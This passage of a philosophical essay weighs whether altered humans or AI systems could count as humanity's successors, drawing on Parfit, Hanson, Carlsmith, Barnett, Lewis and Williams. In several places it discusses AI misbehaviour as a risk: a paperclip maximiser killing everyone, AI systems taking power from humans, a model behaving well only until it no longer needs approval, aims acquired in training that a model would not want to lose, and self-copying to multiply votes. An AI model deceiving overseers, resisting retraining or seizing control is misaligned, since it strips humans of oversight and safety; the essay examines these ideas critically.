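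### Time to notice mistakes

Slow change also gives people time to discover the effects of what they have done. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the daughters, by then mostly in their teens or early twenties. Nobody could have seen this by examining the babies. If doctors alter embryos such as Mira, some harm may likewise appear only when the children grow up, so it would be wise to wait before altering everybody.

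But people can only correct a mistake they recognise, and gradual change can make mistakes harder to notice. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers took the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal. Stocks could therefore shrink enormously over a century without anyone seeing a large drop. A population might lose its sense of humour or its tenderness towards strangers in the same way, whereas people would at least notice if these disappeared overnight.

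Mistakes about values are especially hard to correct, because the people who would have to correct them may no longer see them as mistakes. Changing slowly therefore protects us better against cancers than against becoming callous. It also protects us only while change remains possible. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson explains that the philosopher William MacAskill worries about "value lock-in", a point after which the values that control actions stop changing. A population could take five hundred years to reach such a point and still be unable to turn back.

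### Many generations of change in one lifetime

If AI sped up research so that the changes of 22 generations took only 44 years, with a new step every two years, the chain of small steps could still be unbroken. In Panickssery's simulation, a computer running a thousand times faster than ordinary life would get through a generation in about nine days, and nobody inside it would notice anything odd. But if an AI system worked out what the thousandth generation would be like and built it directly, the generations in between would never have lived, and their lives were part of what Panickssery valued.

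However, compressing the change alters who has to live through it. In an ordinary chain of generations, Ruth keeps her own character until she dies, and the differences appear in other people. If the change takes 44 years and begins when she is 40, she has to choose whether to go through it herself. If she takes every step, she will be 84 with about a tenth of her present features, and on Parfit's view it might be natural to say that an earlier self had gone. If she declines, she will spend her old age among people who got nine-tenths of their features from somewhere else.

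Rapid change weakens endorsement more. Parents usually have about twenty years to see how a child turns out, but engineers who introduced a new type of child every two years would have to approve each one after seeing only toddlers of the previous type. One advantage is that Ruth would still be alive at the end and could say what she thought of the result. In slow change, we can only guess what the first generation would have said. A living woman's objection is also harder to ignore than that of someone who died five centuries ago, provided that those in charge still listen to her.

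The chance to correct mistakes would shrink most, because AI can't make a child grow up in two years. If a harm took twenty years to appear, engineers would have introduced ten more steps before anyone discovered it, and each might depend on the faulty one. Software people are an exception, because engineers could run Isa's life quickly and learn within weeks how she would fare at fifty. But Isa is a person, so testing a bad design this way would give her a bad life.

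### When humanity divides

In all these cases one population changes as a whole. But some people will probably refuse alteration, and the altered and unaltered groups might diverge until they no longer have children together. The common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split similarly, and it would be silly to ask which species is the real continuation of those apes. The question seems more pressing about humanity because we would be the ones dividing.

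Parfit discusses a case in which surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into the body of one of his two identical brothers, whose own brains have been fatally injured. Both resulting people have his memories and character. He might be neither of them, one of them, or both.

A handout on MIT OpenCourseWare gives a good argument that the original person must survive. People have survived the destruction of half their brains, so he would presumably survive if only one of the transplants worked. When both work, the only difference is that there is more of him, which can hardly kill him. But he can't be identical to both, because they are two different people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other, as deRosset (2023) notes in a handout on the case. Parfit concludes that the original person's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival.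 Since this relation isn't identity, identity is not what matters.

The same reasoning applies to humanity. If the altered branch had never existed, we would say that humanity lived on in the unaltered one. If everyone had changed gradually, many people would say that humanity lived on in the altered population. A branch that would count as a continuation on its own should still count as one when the other branch exists.

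It is also easier to say that humanity survives branching than that Parfit's patient survives division, because a population can easily have two populations as parts. Someone might say that the patient survives as one person made up of two others, but Parfit thinks this changes our concept of a person. deRosset is less sure, and mentions corporations. Australia's first peoples had little contact with the rest of the world for tens of thousands of years, and humanity included both groups. The altered and unaltered branches could be parts of one humanity in the same way, at least until they differed so much that the word "humanity" no longer suited both.

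Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies very long-term futures, hopes for far more than two branches. Interviewed by Laurenson in *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity*, he imagines many posthuman offshoots living together like the creatures of a reef, some enormous and inert and others tiny, with strange partnerships and competition between them. In such a future, humanity would have no single heir. Some offshoots would also prey on others, so it matters a good deal what the larger ones do to the smaller ones.

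The branches may also be unequal. The two people in Parfit's case are equally connected to the original, but unaltered humans would have more in common with us than altered humans would, which suggests that they have the better claim to continue humanity. But different things may continue in different branches. After the western Roman Empire fell, the Roman state survived in the east, where citizens still called themselves Romans, while forms of Latin remained everyday speech mainly in the west. If ten thousand unaltered people farmed a valley while billions of altered ones ran the universities and orchestras, our bodies would continue in one place and much of our culture in another. We could describe this completely without deciding which branch continued humanity.

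### Choosing a single heir

Sometimes people must choose a single successor. If a court must give Daniel's house to one of two copies of his upload, saying that both continue him won't settle the case. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, studies such choices mathematically. The main examples are AI systems that developers copy or retrain, but Shkrob means the framework to cover biological and legal succession too. It represents a history as a network of states and changes, where each feature may have no descendants, one or several after a change.

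Shkrob calls a rule for recognising successors structural if it uses only what the model records about them and ignores arbitrary labels. He proves that if two descendants could swap places without altering anything in the model, every structural rule must treat them alike. The two square roots of −1 are an example from algebra. Exchanging i and −i throughout leaves the arithmetic of the complex numbers unchanged, so that arithmetic gives no basis for choosing one over the other.

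This theorem is modest and, as Shkrob says, follows directly from his definition of a structural rule. A structural rule may recognise both descendants as successors, so the theorem doesn't show that neither is one. A contradiction arises only if we add that there must be exactly one heir, which Shkrob describes as a normative premise. If we insist on that premise, we have to break the tie some other way, such as by a record of which copy of Daniel started running first. Shkrob doesn't propose a criterion for the rightful successor.

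The theorem also doesn't apply to altered and unaltered humans, because any reasonably detailed model would record their genetic differences, so swapping the two groups would change the model. Structural rules can therefore be used to select one group, but there are far too many such rules. One selects the group with the older genome, another the group with more members, and another the group that keeps more of our books. As Shkrob observes, adding detail may reveal a difference between two candidates without showing that the difference justifies choosing one of them.

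New facts could still change what people think about a tie. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that before anyone knew about DNA, which of several men was a child's father might have seemed to depend only on which of them accepted the role. Genetics then supplied a further fact that many societies care about. He suggests that a future science of consciousness might similarly connect a person with only one of two copies that work in exactly the same way. This could matter a great deal to Daniel, but it is harder to see how it could settle which branch continues humanity, because humanity has no consciousness of its own for such a science to trace.

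If people do choose a single heir, they may choose badly. For example, a government of altered humans might declare that only altered humans are humanity's heirs and deny unaltered humans any say in the future. Later generations could reverse this by recognising the descendants of the people it excluded. But Shkrob shows that in some histories people could correct an exclusion at every stage and never do. Recognition also becomes impossible if the excluded branch dies out.

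## What successors would have to carry on

A branch of humanity could survive and still carry on very little of what we care about. Suppose Ruth founds a village choir. If people still sing in it a century later, its success is the success of something she began, even if they sing in a language she never learned and to tunes she would have disliked. If her successors have sold the hall and run a profitable car park under the choir's name, the choir has not flourished, even if the car park has. Nothing is flourishing if a machine plays old recordings every evening to an empty hall.

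We can ask whether the lives of a successor population would go well, and also whether that would be a success of ours. The main candidates for what the population must inherit are consciousness, separate individuals, art and curiosity, moral concern, and particular traditions. Without consciousness, there may be nobody whose life could go well. Traditions matter to the second question because they help make the success ours.

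### Alexander's two stories

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes two futures in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In the optimistic one, AI systems resemble humans but are cleverer, with recognisable hopes and dreams. They live peacefully alongside people, and some merge with them. The AI systems and cyborgs then settle the galaxy, while most humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robot lovers to each other. The new civilisation remembers its human forebears fondly. We couldn't understand its art, any more than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*, but it would still be art. Its factions squabble over politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past.

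In the pessimistic story, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Neither it nor any of its parts is conscious. It does research only to make paperclips more efficiently, has no art or philosophy, and destroys all records of human history to use their atoms.

Alexander expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between the two stories, and he could regard it as catastrophic or basically fine depending on the details. Almost everyone will prefer the first story, but the two differ in so many ways, including a massacre, that we can infer little from this preference about which differences matter. We have to consider each difference separately.

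Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI, which would preserve what we value. Alexander doubts that we will merge by default. He says people have never merged with swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm. A brain implant that does sums is little better than a handheld calculator, and a real merger would rewire the brain so thoroughly that it might no longer be yours. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

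The chess example gives good reason to think that merged beings would eventually lose a competition against pure AI. But people have reasons to merge with machines besides competing with AI. Thousands already have cochlear implants because they want to hear, and Daniel got his implants to support his memory.

### Successors without consciousness

Alexander thinks it would be a loss, perhaps a total one, if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever. If we are lucky, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. If not, only a few of the useful ways to process information produce it. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AI systems have nothing like them. This is weak evidence that those systems are not conscious, since brain waves may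 accompany consciousness in brains without being necessary for it elsewhere.

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça think that even unconscious successors could be worth creating. They imagine silicon successors taking over after Earth becomes uninhabitable for carbon-based life. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), they explain to their critic Walter Glannon that these successors would be AI systems rather than uploaded human minds. Engineers would give them as much knowledge as possible and the behavioural dispositions typical of human beings, favouring the better ones, so the machines would lack some of our selfish and aggressive tendencies. They would need enough freedom to cope with a changing environment, so nobody could guarantee that they would build a good society.

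The proposal is meant as insurance against a disaster such as runaway climate change. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that we might do better to spend the effort on preventing extinction. He also points out that the successors might not be safe from a hostile superintelligence, which could want their computing resources for itself. A friendly AI strong enough to protect them could presumably protect us too.

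In their reply, *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça say that we can try to prevent extinction and prepare for it at the same time. This is fair, since people buy both smoke alarms and fire insurance, and Erler accepts that ignoring the worst case could be irresponsible. His better objection is that leaving successors may achieve nothing of value.

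Erler first considers how much we might gain from unconscious successors. If the psychological approach and functionalism are both right, an unconscious machine could have the mental links to one of us that would let that person survive human extinction as an "AI zombie". Survival might even be good for her if knowledge, skill and achieving her aims are good without any experience of them. Erler isn't persuaded. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if we became superb pianists or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read.

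Few people would. Many novelists care whether their last book gets finished after they die, but they usually hope that somebody will read it, so their concern is weak evidence that achievements matter without experience. In Erler's example there are no readers either, so it is hard to see what the finished book would be for.

Lavazza and Vilaça accept that intrinsic value may depend on sentience, but they argue that unconscious successors could still have instrumental value. Such successors could be witnesses to what humans did. They could also help to bring consciousness back, either by developing conscious machines or by reproducing and speeding up the natural processes that led to conscious life on Earth. In their reply to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça add that successors might be hybrids, with lab-grown human brain tissue connected to digital devices.

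A witness that experiences nothing seems little better than a library, which is valuable only if someone eventually reads the books. Helping to bring consciousness back is a much better reason to build such machines. They would look after what we left behind until conscious beings returned, but if none ever did, this work would benefit no one. The proposal therefore makes consciousness look more important, since the machines are worth building mainly for the sake of conscious beings who might follow them. Erler similarly concludes that the case would be much stronger for conscious AI systems that had inherited our better qualities.

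Lavazza and Vilaça cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues to show that artificial successors might not be categorically different from us. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4 a personality questionnaire and behavioural tests of trust, fairness, risk aversion and cooperation. Its results closely resembled those of randomly chosen people from many countries. These results are evidence about behaviour and don't show whether the system felt anything, or how machines would behave after several generations on a planet without people.

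Someone would also have to decide which human dispositions to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça expect moral disagreement about this and suggest that machine learning could make the selection less controversial. But a learning system needs examples or a goal, and people who disagree about the value of obedience will probably disagree about whose judgments to train it on.

### Individuals, art and curiosity

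Alexander would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. Millions of instances of a model like GPT already run at once, but he isn't sure whether a large group of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. A hive mind might be very happy, but it could not carry on friendship, justice, conversation or most jokes, because these require at least two people.

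Individuals can start out identical. Engineers could make two copies of Isa, and after a year apart they might miss each other, disagree about their parents and keep secrets. If they pooled all their memories every night, it would be much less clear that there were two of them. So whether the copies have separate lives matters more than how many there are.

Alexander also lists art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would emerge from almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximiser has to study physics, but others might not. Music may be a by-product of how the human brain is built, and people may make much of their art to impress one another, which a hive mind would have no reason to do. If designers optimised an AI system ruthlessly for one goal, it might lose both music and art.

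A mind can know a lot of science without being curious. A paperclip maximiser would stop studying beetles once it was sure they had no bearing on paperclips, whereas some people have happily spent their lives studying beetles. Our successors could therefore know far more physics than we do without carrying on our curiosity.

Our successors' art would be harder to judge, especially if we couldn't understand it. We might have to go by how they treated it, such as whether they returned to it for its own sake and argued about which works were good. It needn't resemble ours, and not every successor would have to care about it, just as plenty of people have good lives without music. But a civilisation in which nobody made anything for pleasure would have lost something important.

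### Moral concern and particular traditions

Successors could meet every condition so far and still be cruel. The Athenians of the fifth century BC were conscious individuals who excelled at drama, sculpture and philosophy. They also kept slaves, and when they captured the island of Melos in 416 BC they killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not use force. But successors who never harmed us might still treat their own weaker members abominably, and then we could hardly be proud of them.

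Successors needn't share our moral opinions in detail, since ours have changed a good deal and some are probably still wrong. It matters more that they care what happens to others and can discover that they have been treating someone badly. If Tomas's generation extended its sympathy to creatures Ruth had never thought about, she might find this odd, but they would be continuing something she taught her children.

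Particular traditions also matter for personal reasons. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when humanity disappears. In his view, we want successors so that someone will think about us and our work after we have gone, much as people want children so that they can leave behind something they value. He regards this desire as a proper part of an ethical life, though people can take it too far.

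If he is right, it is important that our successors know who we were, but they don't have to live as we did. Historians know a great deal about gladiator fights without wanting to bring them back. Humanity has also survived the disappearance of most languages people have ever spoken, though each disappearance was a loss, especially to the language's last speakers.

So no single tradition seems necessary. Ruth would be sorry if her great-grandchildren gave up her cooking, but she would get over it. But if they gave up every tradition at once, little except ancestry would make their success hers. A choir can replace all its songs over a century and still be the same choir, because at each stage the older members teach the newer ones something.

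### Hanson on value drift

All this would give us a reason to prefer human descendants to AI systems if we could trust human descendants to keep what we value. Robin Hanson thinks we can't. He expects value drift, the change in what a population cares about from one generation to the next, to make human values very different from ours even without AI.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson assumes that human culture is very plastic and that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change. He also assumes that these rates will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. They would be "unaligned" with us, which is what people fear about AI.

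Hanson expects this to cause conflict. In a 2012 comment on “Intelligence Explosion”, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about superhuman AI, he pointed out that when change speeds up and lives don't get shorter, each person sees more change in a lifetime. Older people then live alongside younger ones who have more power and whose values they dislike. He therefore considers it arbitrary to single out AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he writes that we treat AI systems as alien "others" partly from prejudice against metal minds and partly from a fear of change, which our ignorance of future AI makes worse.

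At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now, or about forty generations. Starting from a loss of 10% per generation, we would keep only about 1.5% of our features if all were equally at risk, but about 48% if half were very stable. So even if Hanson is right about the pace, how much we would keep depends heavily on whether human values have a stable core.

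In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange about this between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Grace suggested that people change their minds about means while core values, such as experiencing happiness, stay much the same. She added that AI could perhaps have any values, whereas humans can't because we are a particular kind of animal. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows human values can vary extremely widely.

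Hanson's example is doubtful, since Aristotle made happiness the goal of life, although he meant living well, not just feeling good. Anthropology shows that the core must be smaller than most people assume. But it can't show that human values could change without limit, because everyone anthropologists have studied had a human brain and body. People everywhere dislike pain and become attached to children. Hanson's conclusion is more plausible for people whose brains have been radically enhanced.

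### Carlsmith's reply, premise by premise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the charge of "othering" so that we can see where it might fail. As Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs it, Hanson's argument runs:

1. People worried about AI fear future AI systems much more than future humans. They think AI systems are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
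2. AI systems are not in fact more likely to do these things or to have such values.
3. Therefore the greater fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Carlsmith doesn't dispute that people have the fears in premise 1, but he denies that they are always prejudice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn that AI may kill everyone, is willing to care about the welfare of sentient AI and doesn't mind that it would be made of silicon. Some differences also deserve fear. If Bob, unlike you, likes to murder people, you may reasonably try to stop him from gaining power. Tolerance has never required us to ignore differences like that, and any moral view has to treat some differences as important, such as those that make it acceptable to eat apples but not babies.

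Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Hanson argues, among other things, that AI systems will resemble us because companies will design them for roles that humans now fill. He also argues that laws and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith finds this under-argued. A system that does an accountant's job well needn't care about anything accountants care about. Laws protect us partly because the people who might like to break them don't hold most of the power. If AI systems held most of the power, it is unclear why laws would keep protecting us.

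One commenter under Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson by arguing that AI systems would not form a united front. Clever people don't gang up on everyone else, because they have little in common besides being clever. Anyone planning a coup also has to tell others, any of whom might expose it. Another commenter replies that if most AI systems don't reliably have good aims, humans may fare just as badly even if the systems are not united. Rivalry among the European powers that divided up Africa in the 1880s did little to protect Africans.

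Hanson's other argument for premise 2 is that future humans will be less like us than we expect. Carlsmith suspects this is exaggerated but accepts it for the sake of argument. If human values would drift until our descendants cared about nothing we could see any worth in, anyone who wants the future to be good would have a reason to influence human values as well, and no less reason to worry about AI. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, since a person who worries about only one danger can become consistent by worrying about both. But in a later essay, Carlsmith notes that people who think this way tend to classify more and more humans as "misaligned", and someone who trusts nobody else's values may be dangerous too.

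Hanson argues that the ancient Greeks would have disliked many of our values, yet surely we are glad that they didn't make us more Greek. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad to have the values they have. If we created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. A better question is whether the Greeks, after thinking it over, would be glad that they hadn't interfered with us. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could convince him that he was wrong, and he would then be relieved that he hadn't prevented its abolition.

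Hanson can't give that answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection, their example gives us no reason to be relaxed about our own descendants. A more moderate defender of drift could say that argument caused some of the changes and accident caused the rest. We might then accept a lot of drift so that our descendants could correct our mistakes, provided that a good argument could still persuade them.

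### Barnett on giving AI some control

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, is more hopeful about what AI systems would inherit. He expects those trained on human data to share many of our social and moral concepts even if nobody manages to align them fully, and he thinks they will probably be conscious. He would give them legal rights and some control of the future, as he would give some control to human children who don't share his exact values. They could then pursue their goals by working, trading and owning property, without having to overthrow anyone. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he says people usually prioritise preserving the human species because of a bias that automatically favours humans and neglects the value AI systems might create.

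The main difficulty is that human children vary much less than AI systems could. Parents don't have to teach a baby to get hungry, enjoy play or become attached to people, and because of how the human brain develops, most upbringings produce somebody recognisable. Growing up alongside the Kelloggs' son didn't make the chimpanzee Gua human. A neural network that learns differently from a brain could likewise absorb human culture and become something quite unlike us.

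Barnett can reply that he judges AI systems by their behaviour rather than their upbringing. He thought that GPT-4, released in 2023, seemed to understand ethics well, and that the simplest explanation was that its training had worked. Its behaviour is some evidence for this. But a system can understand our moral concepts without caring about what they describe. A successful confidence trickster, for example, has to understand trust very well. Like Tegmark's robotic children, a system might also behave well only until it no longer needed our approval.

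Each child also gets only a small share of control. When Daniel turned eighteen, he got one vote among millions, and older people kept theirs. An AI system with one vote could copy itself and have a million votes the next day unless the law prevented it. Giving AI systems "some control" would therefore require deliberately limiting their share, which parents have never needed to do with their children.

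### How far parents may shape a child

Building the right values into successors as firmly as possible might reduce the uncertainty about what they will value, but it could also wrong them. Parents can wrong a child by controlling her too much as well as by neglecting her. A father harms his daughter if he never teaches her to read, and also if he makes it impossible for her ever to disagree with him.

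The philosopher Joel Feinberg explained why this is wrong in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). A child has some rights that she can exercise only once she grows up, such as the right to choose her own work or religion. Her parents can violate these rights while she is still a child by closing off the choices she would have had. Feinberg discussed Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school early. A child with so little schooling might be fit for only one way of life, and he thought that education should leave children with as many open opportunities as possible.

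No upbringing leaves every option open, since a girl who spends her childhood practising the violin probably won't become an Olympic gymnast. So a sensible version of the right requires a good range of lives and the ability to choose among them. It would still rule out designing Isa so that she could only want to run the family business.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetically designing children. A teenager can argue with her parents about how they brought her up and reject much of it, because upbringing works largely through words and example, but she can't argue with a gene they chose for her. Habermas worried that a designed person might not feel she was the sole author of her life, and that she could never be on an equal footing with her designers. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, since we can presume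 she would agree to it.

Mira could point out that nobody can argue with genes that came by chance either. Habermas answers that nobody planned those genes. That matters if parents design a child to be musical and she turns out to hate music. It matters less if they give her good health or a quick mind, which would help with almost any plan she made for herself. His objection is therefore fairly weak against Mira's treatment and much stronger against designers who choose all of a successor's tastes and loyalties.

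### Lewis and Carlsmith on fixing the future

In his lectures *The Abolition of Man*, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1944) argues that what we call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. He feared that one age could eventually learn to make its descendants whatever it pleased, through eugenics and scientific education. Everyone born afterwards would be weaker, even with wonderful machines, because that age would already have decided how they would use them. A few hundred "conditioners" would then rule over billions of people.

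Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children's values. Lewis thought they could do so legitimately because they answered to the same objective morality that they taught, which he called the Tao and claimed to find in cultures all over the world. He compared a Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son this, to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who thinks it false but useful for his son to believe is more like a poultry-keeper. The conditioners no longer believe in the Tao, so Lewis thought they could shape people only in this second way.

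In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith takes Lewis's worry seriously because AI could put a small group of people in the conditioners' position. But he rejects the claim that, without an objective morality, shaping people's values must be tyranny. If that were true, it would be unfortunate, but it wouldn't show that an objective morality exists. Lewis's reasoning would also condemn ordinary parents. A small child has no settled values that her parents could simply respect. Carlsmith describes her as partly clay, and her parents can't avoid helping to form her.

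Carlsmith also distinguishes creating someone with certain values from changing the values of someone who already exists. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who loves only paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to be alive. This is different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain, because Alice never existed. Bob is not a slave either. If he gets a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, he will choose joy, as you knew he would, but he will choose it because he loves it, and not because anyone is threatening him. Everyone's character has causes, and Carlsmith sees no reason why Bob should be less free because one of his was another person's intention.

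The example shows that designed people can be free, but it doesn't answer everything Lewis says. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Each copy could be as free as Bob, yet the dictator would still be a tyrant over the future. Feinberg's idea helps explain why. Ruth's generation could reject many of its grandparents' opinions. If it fixed the opinions of everyone who came later, it would deny them that freedom. This would be wrong even if there were an objective morality and Ruth's generation had got it right. As Carlsmith remarks, the Tao needn't permit pinning people down and altering their brains until they accept it.

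Training an AI with present methods is less like creating a new person, Bob, than like altering an existing one, Alice. Developers adjust a network repeatedly, so it may acquire aims during training that it would not want to lose. If such a system matters morally, continuing to train it could resemble brainwashing. Carlsmith thinks that self-defence can sometimes justify even this. If a Nazi is about to kill five children and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart that makes him permanently kind, you may do so. But you may not shoot the dart at a law-abiding neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her backyard. By the same reasoning, we could be justified in changing an AI system that would otherwise kill people, but not in making a peaceful one share all our tastes.

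We also couldn't avoid responsibility by leaving our successors' values to chance. Carlsmith points out that nature also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. If Isa's engineers picked her character at random and she turned out to be miserable, their wish not to impose anything on her would not excuse them.

The parents would do better to give their daughter traits that she could use to question their other choices, such as curiosity and concern for others. A curious and kind person may discover that her parents were wrong about something important, including how they treated her. Unlike these traits, the family's songs and religion should be things she is able to give up, though her parents may teach her both and hope that she loves them.

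## Whether we may prefer our own kind

Suppose a successor population had everything we could reasonably ask of it, including consciousness, curiosity, kindness and some of our songs. Someone might still prefer that the future belong to human beings. If they couldn't name anything the successors lacked, some people would call that preference a prejudice.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, seems to have thought that preferring our own kind is a prejudice. He argued about AI with Elon Musk at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. The most detailed account is in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation whose sources included two people who were there. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the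 best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Isaacson (2023) places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013. He reports that Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, since that would only be the next stage of evolution. Page also asked why a machine's consciousness, if it could have one, would not be just as valuable as a human's. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

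The harshest version comes from Musk himself. He testified in 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and the story supported his claim that he had helped found it as a charity to counter Google. The jury rejected his suit that May, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. We know Page's side of the conversation only through other people. There is better evidence for his general outlook than for the remark about extinction, since Tegmark's *Life 3.0* also describes him calling digital life a natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution", according to the essay excerpted by Slashdot.

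The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 when writing about animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by arguing that an animal's pain counts as much as equal human pain. But someone can accept this without wanting animals to take humanity's place. Musk answered Page's question about the worth of machine minds by saying what he wanted, so he could likewise have agreed that a machine's consciousness would be just as valuable as his own and still have preferred humanity to continue.

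### Panickssery's argument from family

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery defends this kind of answer. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, a preference she takes to be hardwired. She prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and she would certainly not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She objects that successionists leave no room for such a preference.

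Philosophers call giving extra weight to some beings because of your relation to them partiality. Panickssery doesn't think her own family is objectively special. In the discussion under her essay, she says it would be weird to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. She expects them to agree on something more general, such as a right to prefer one's own family, or the continued existence of the species. She also thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if extinction were nearly inevitable. Similarly, a woman with no heirs may leave her house to a stranger without wanting to have no heirs.

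Her example is a weak test of whether we may prefer our own kind, because killing or sterilising people is wrong regardless of whom we prefer. A better test leaves out the harm. Suppose that the day after Daniel's birth, the hospital offers to exchange him for a baby who will grow up cleverer and kinder. Another loving couple will raise Daniel, so neither child loses anything. Ruth would refuse, and nobody would expect her to prove that Daniel was the better baby.

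But Ruth is refusing to give up a particular baby whom she already loves, and she has no such bond with a great-great-grandchild who may never exist. If people had fewer children and AI systems gradually took their place, no one would have given up a living child. Taken strictly, then, the argument from family justifies protecting only people who are already here. To justify protecting humanity's future, it must appeal to an attachment to humanity itself, like the attachment someone may have to a choir that will outlast all its present members. Many people have this attachment, but some say they feel no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to the AI systems of that time.

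One reader objected that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, which he works very hard to ignore. Another replied that this example is misleading, because acting on that urge damages other things he cares about, whereas preferring one's family need not. Both have a point. A preference isn't justified just because it is innate, so Panickssery also has to endorse her own preference after thinking about it. She evidently does, and Ruth probably would endorse hers too.

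### What parental love supports

Moravec and Sutton appeal to parental love to persuade us to accept successors who differ from us, while Panickssery appeals to family love to persuade us to refuse them. Both appeals are possible because parents don't love a child for qualities that another child might have more of. If Ruth loved Daniel for his cleverness, she would love him less for turning out ordinary, and the hospital's offer would tempt her. Because she loves him as her son, she accepts him however he turns out and would not exchange him for anyone.

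In a family these attitudes go together because they concern the same child. In the case of AI they no longer go together, because people disagree about who our children are. According to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, Elon Musk told the court that AI is like "a very smart child" whom you can't really control once it grows up, though you can try to give it good values. Someone can accept this comparison and still point out that we already have human children. A couple who adopt a girl should love her as their own, but they needn't give her their son's bedroom and put him out in the street.

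Page's contest between many kinds of intelligence is very unlike parental love, since parents of three children don't hope that the cleverest will drive out the other two. If AI systems really were our children, we would also have reason not to exchange them for better ones, just as Ruth refused to exchange Daniel. A company that deleted a conscious model because its next one was better would be making that kind of exchange.

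The reader who tries to ignore his urge to hurt opponents also said that before accepting a successor, he would want to meet it and know that it gave him the same joy as watching a young child play and learn. He thinks we might create beings more worthy of love than humans. Perhaps we could, and then we should love them. But it wouldn't follow that Ruth should let them take Daniel's place, because she didn't choose him by comparing how much love various babies deserved.

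### Williams on the human prejudice

Bernard Williams defended siding with humans in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006. He thought the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. We value things from our own point of view, he argued, and from there the fact that someone is human is an ordinary and intelligible reason to help them.

Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens taking charge of the Earth. They get to know us very well and conclude that the world would be better without us. Some humans are persuaded and want to help. Williams thought the natural question to ask them was "Which side are you on?"

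His argument is effective against Page's appeal to cosmic evolution. If the cosmos has no preferences, it can't want digital life to come next. But the argument allows us to prefer humanity without requiring it. People who care about conscious minds wherever they find them also value things from their own standpoint, and their concern is a human value too.

Williams's aliens also plan to get rid of living people, which would be reason enough to resist them even if he were wrong about everything else. If they only settled nearby and had larger families than ours, it would be much less obvious that there were two sides to choose between.

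### Cohen on keeping what exists

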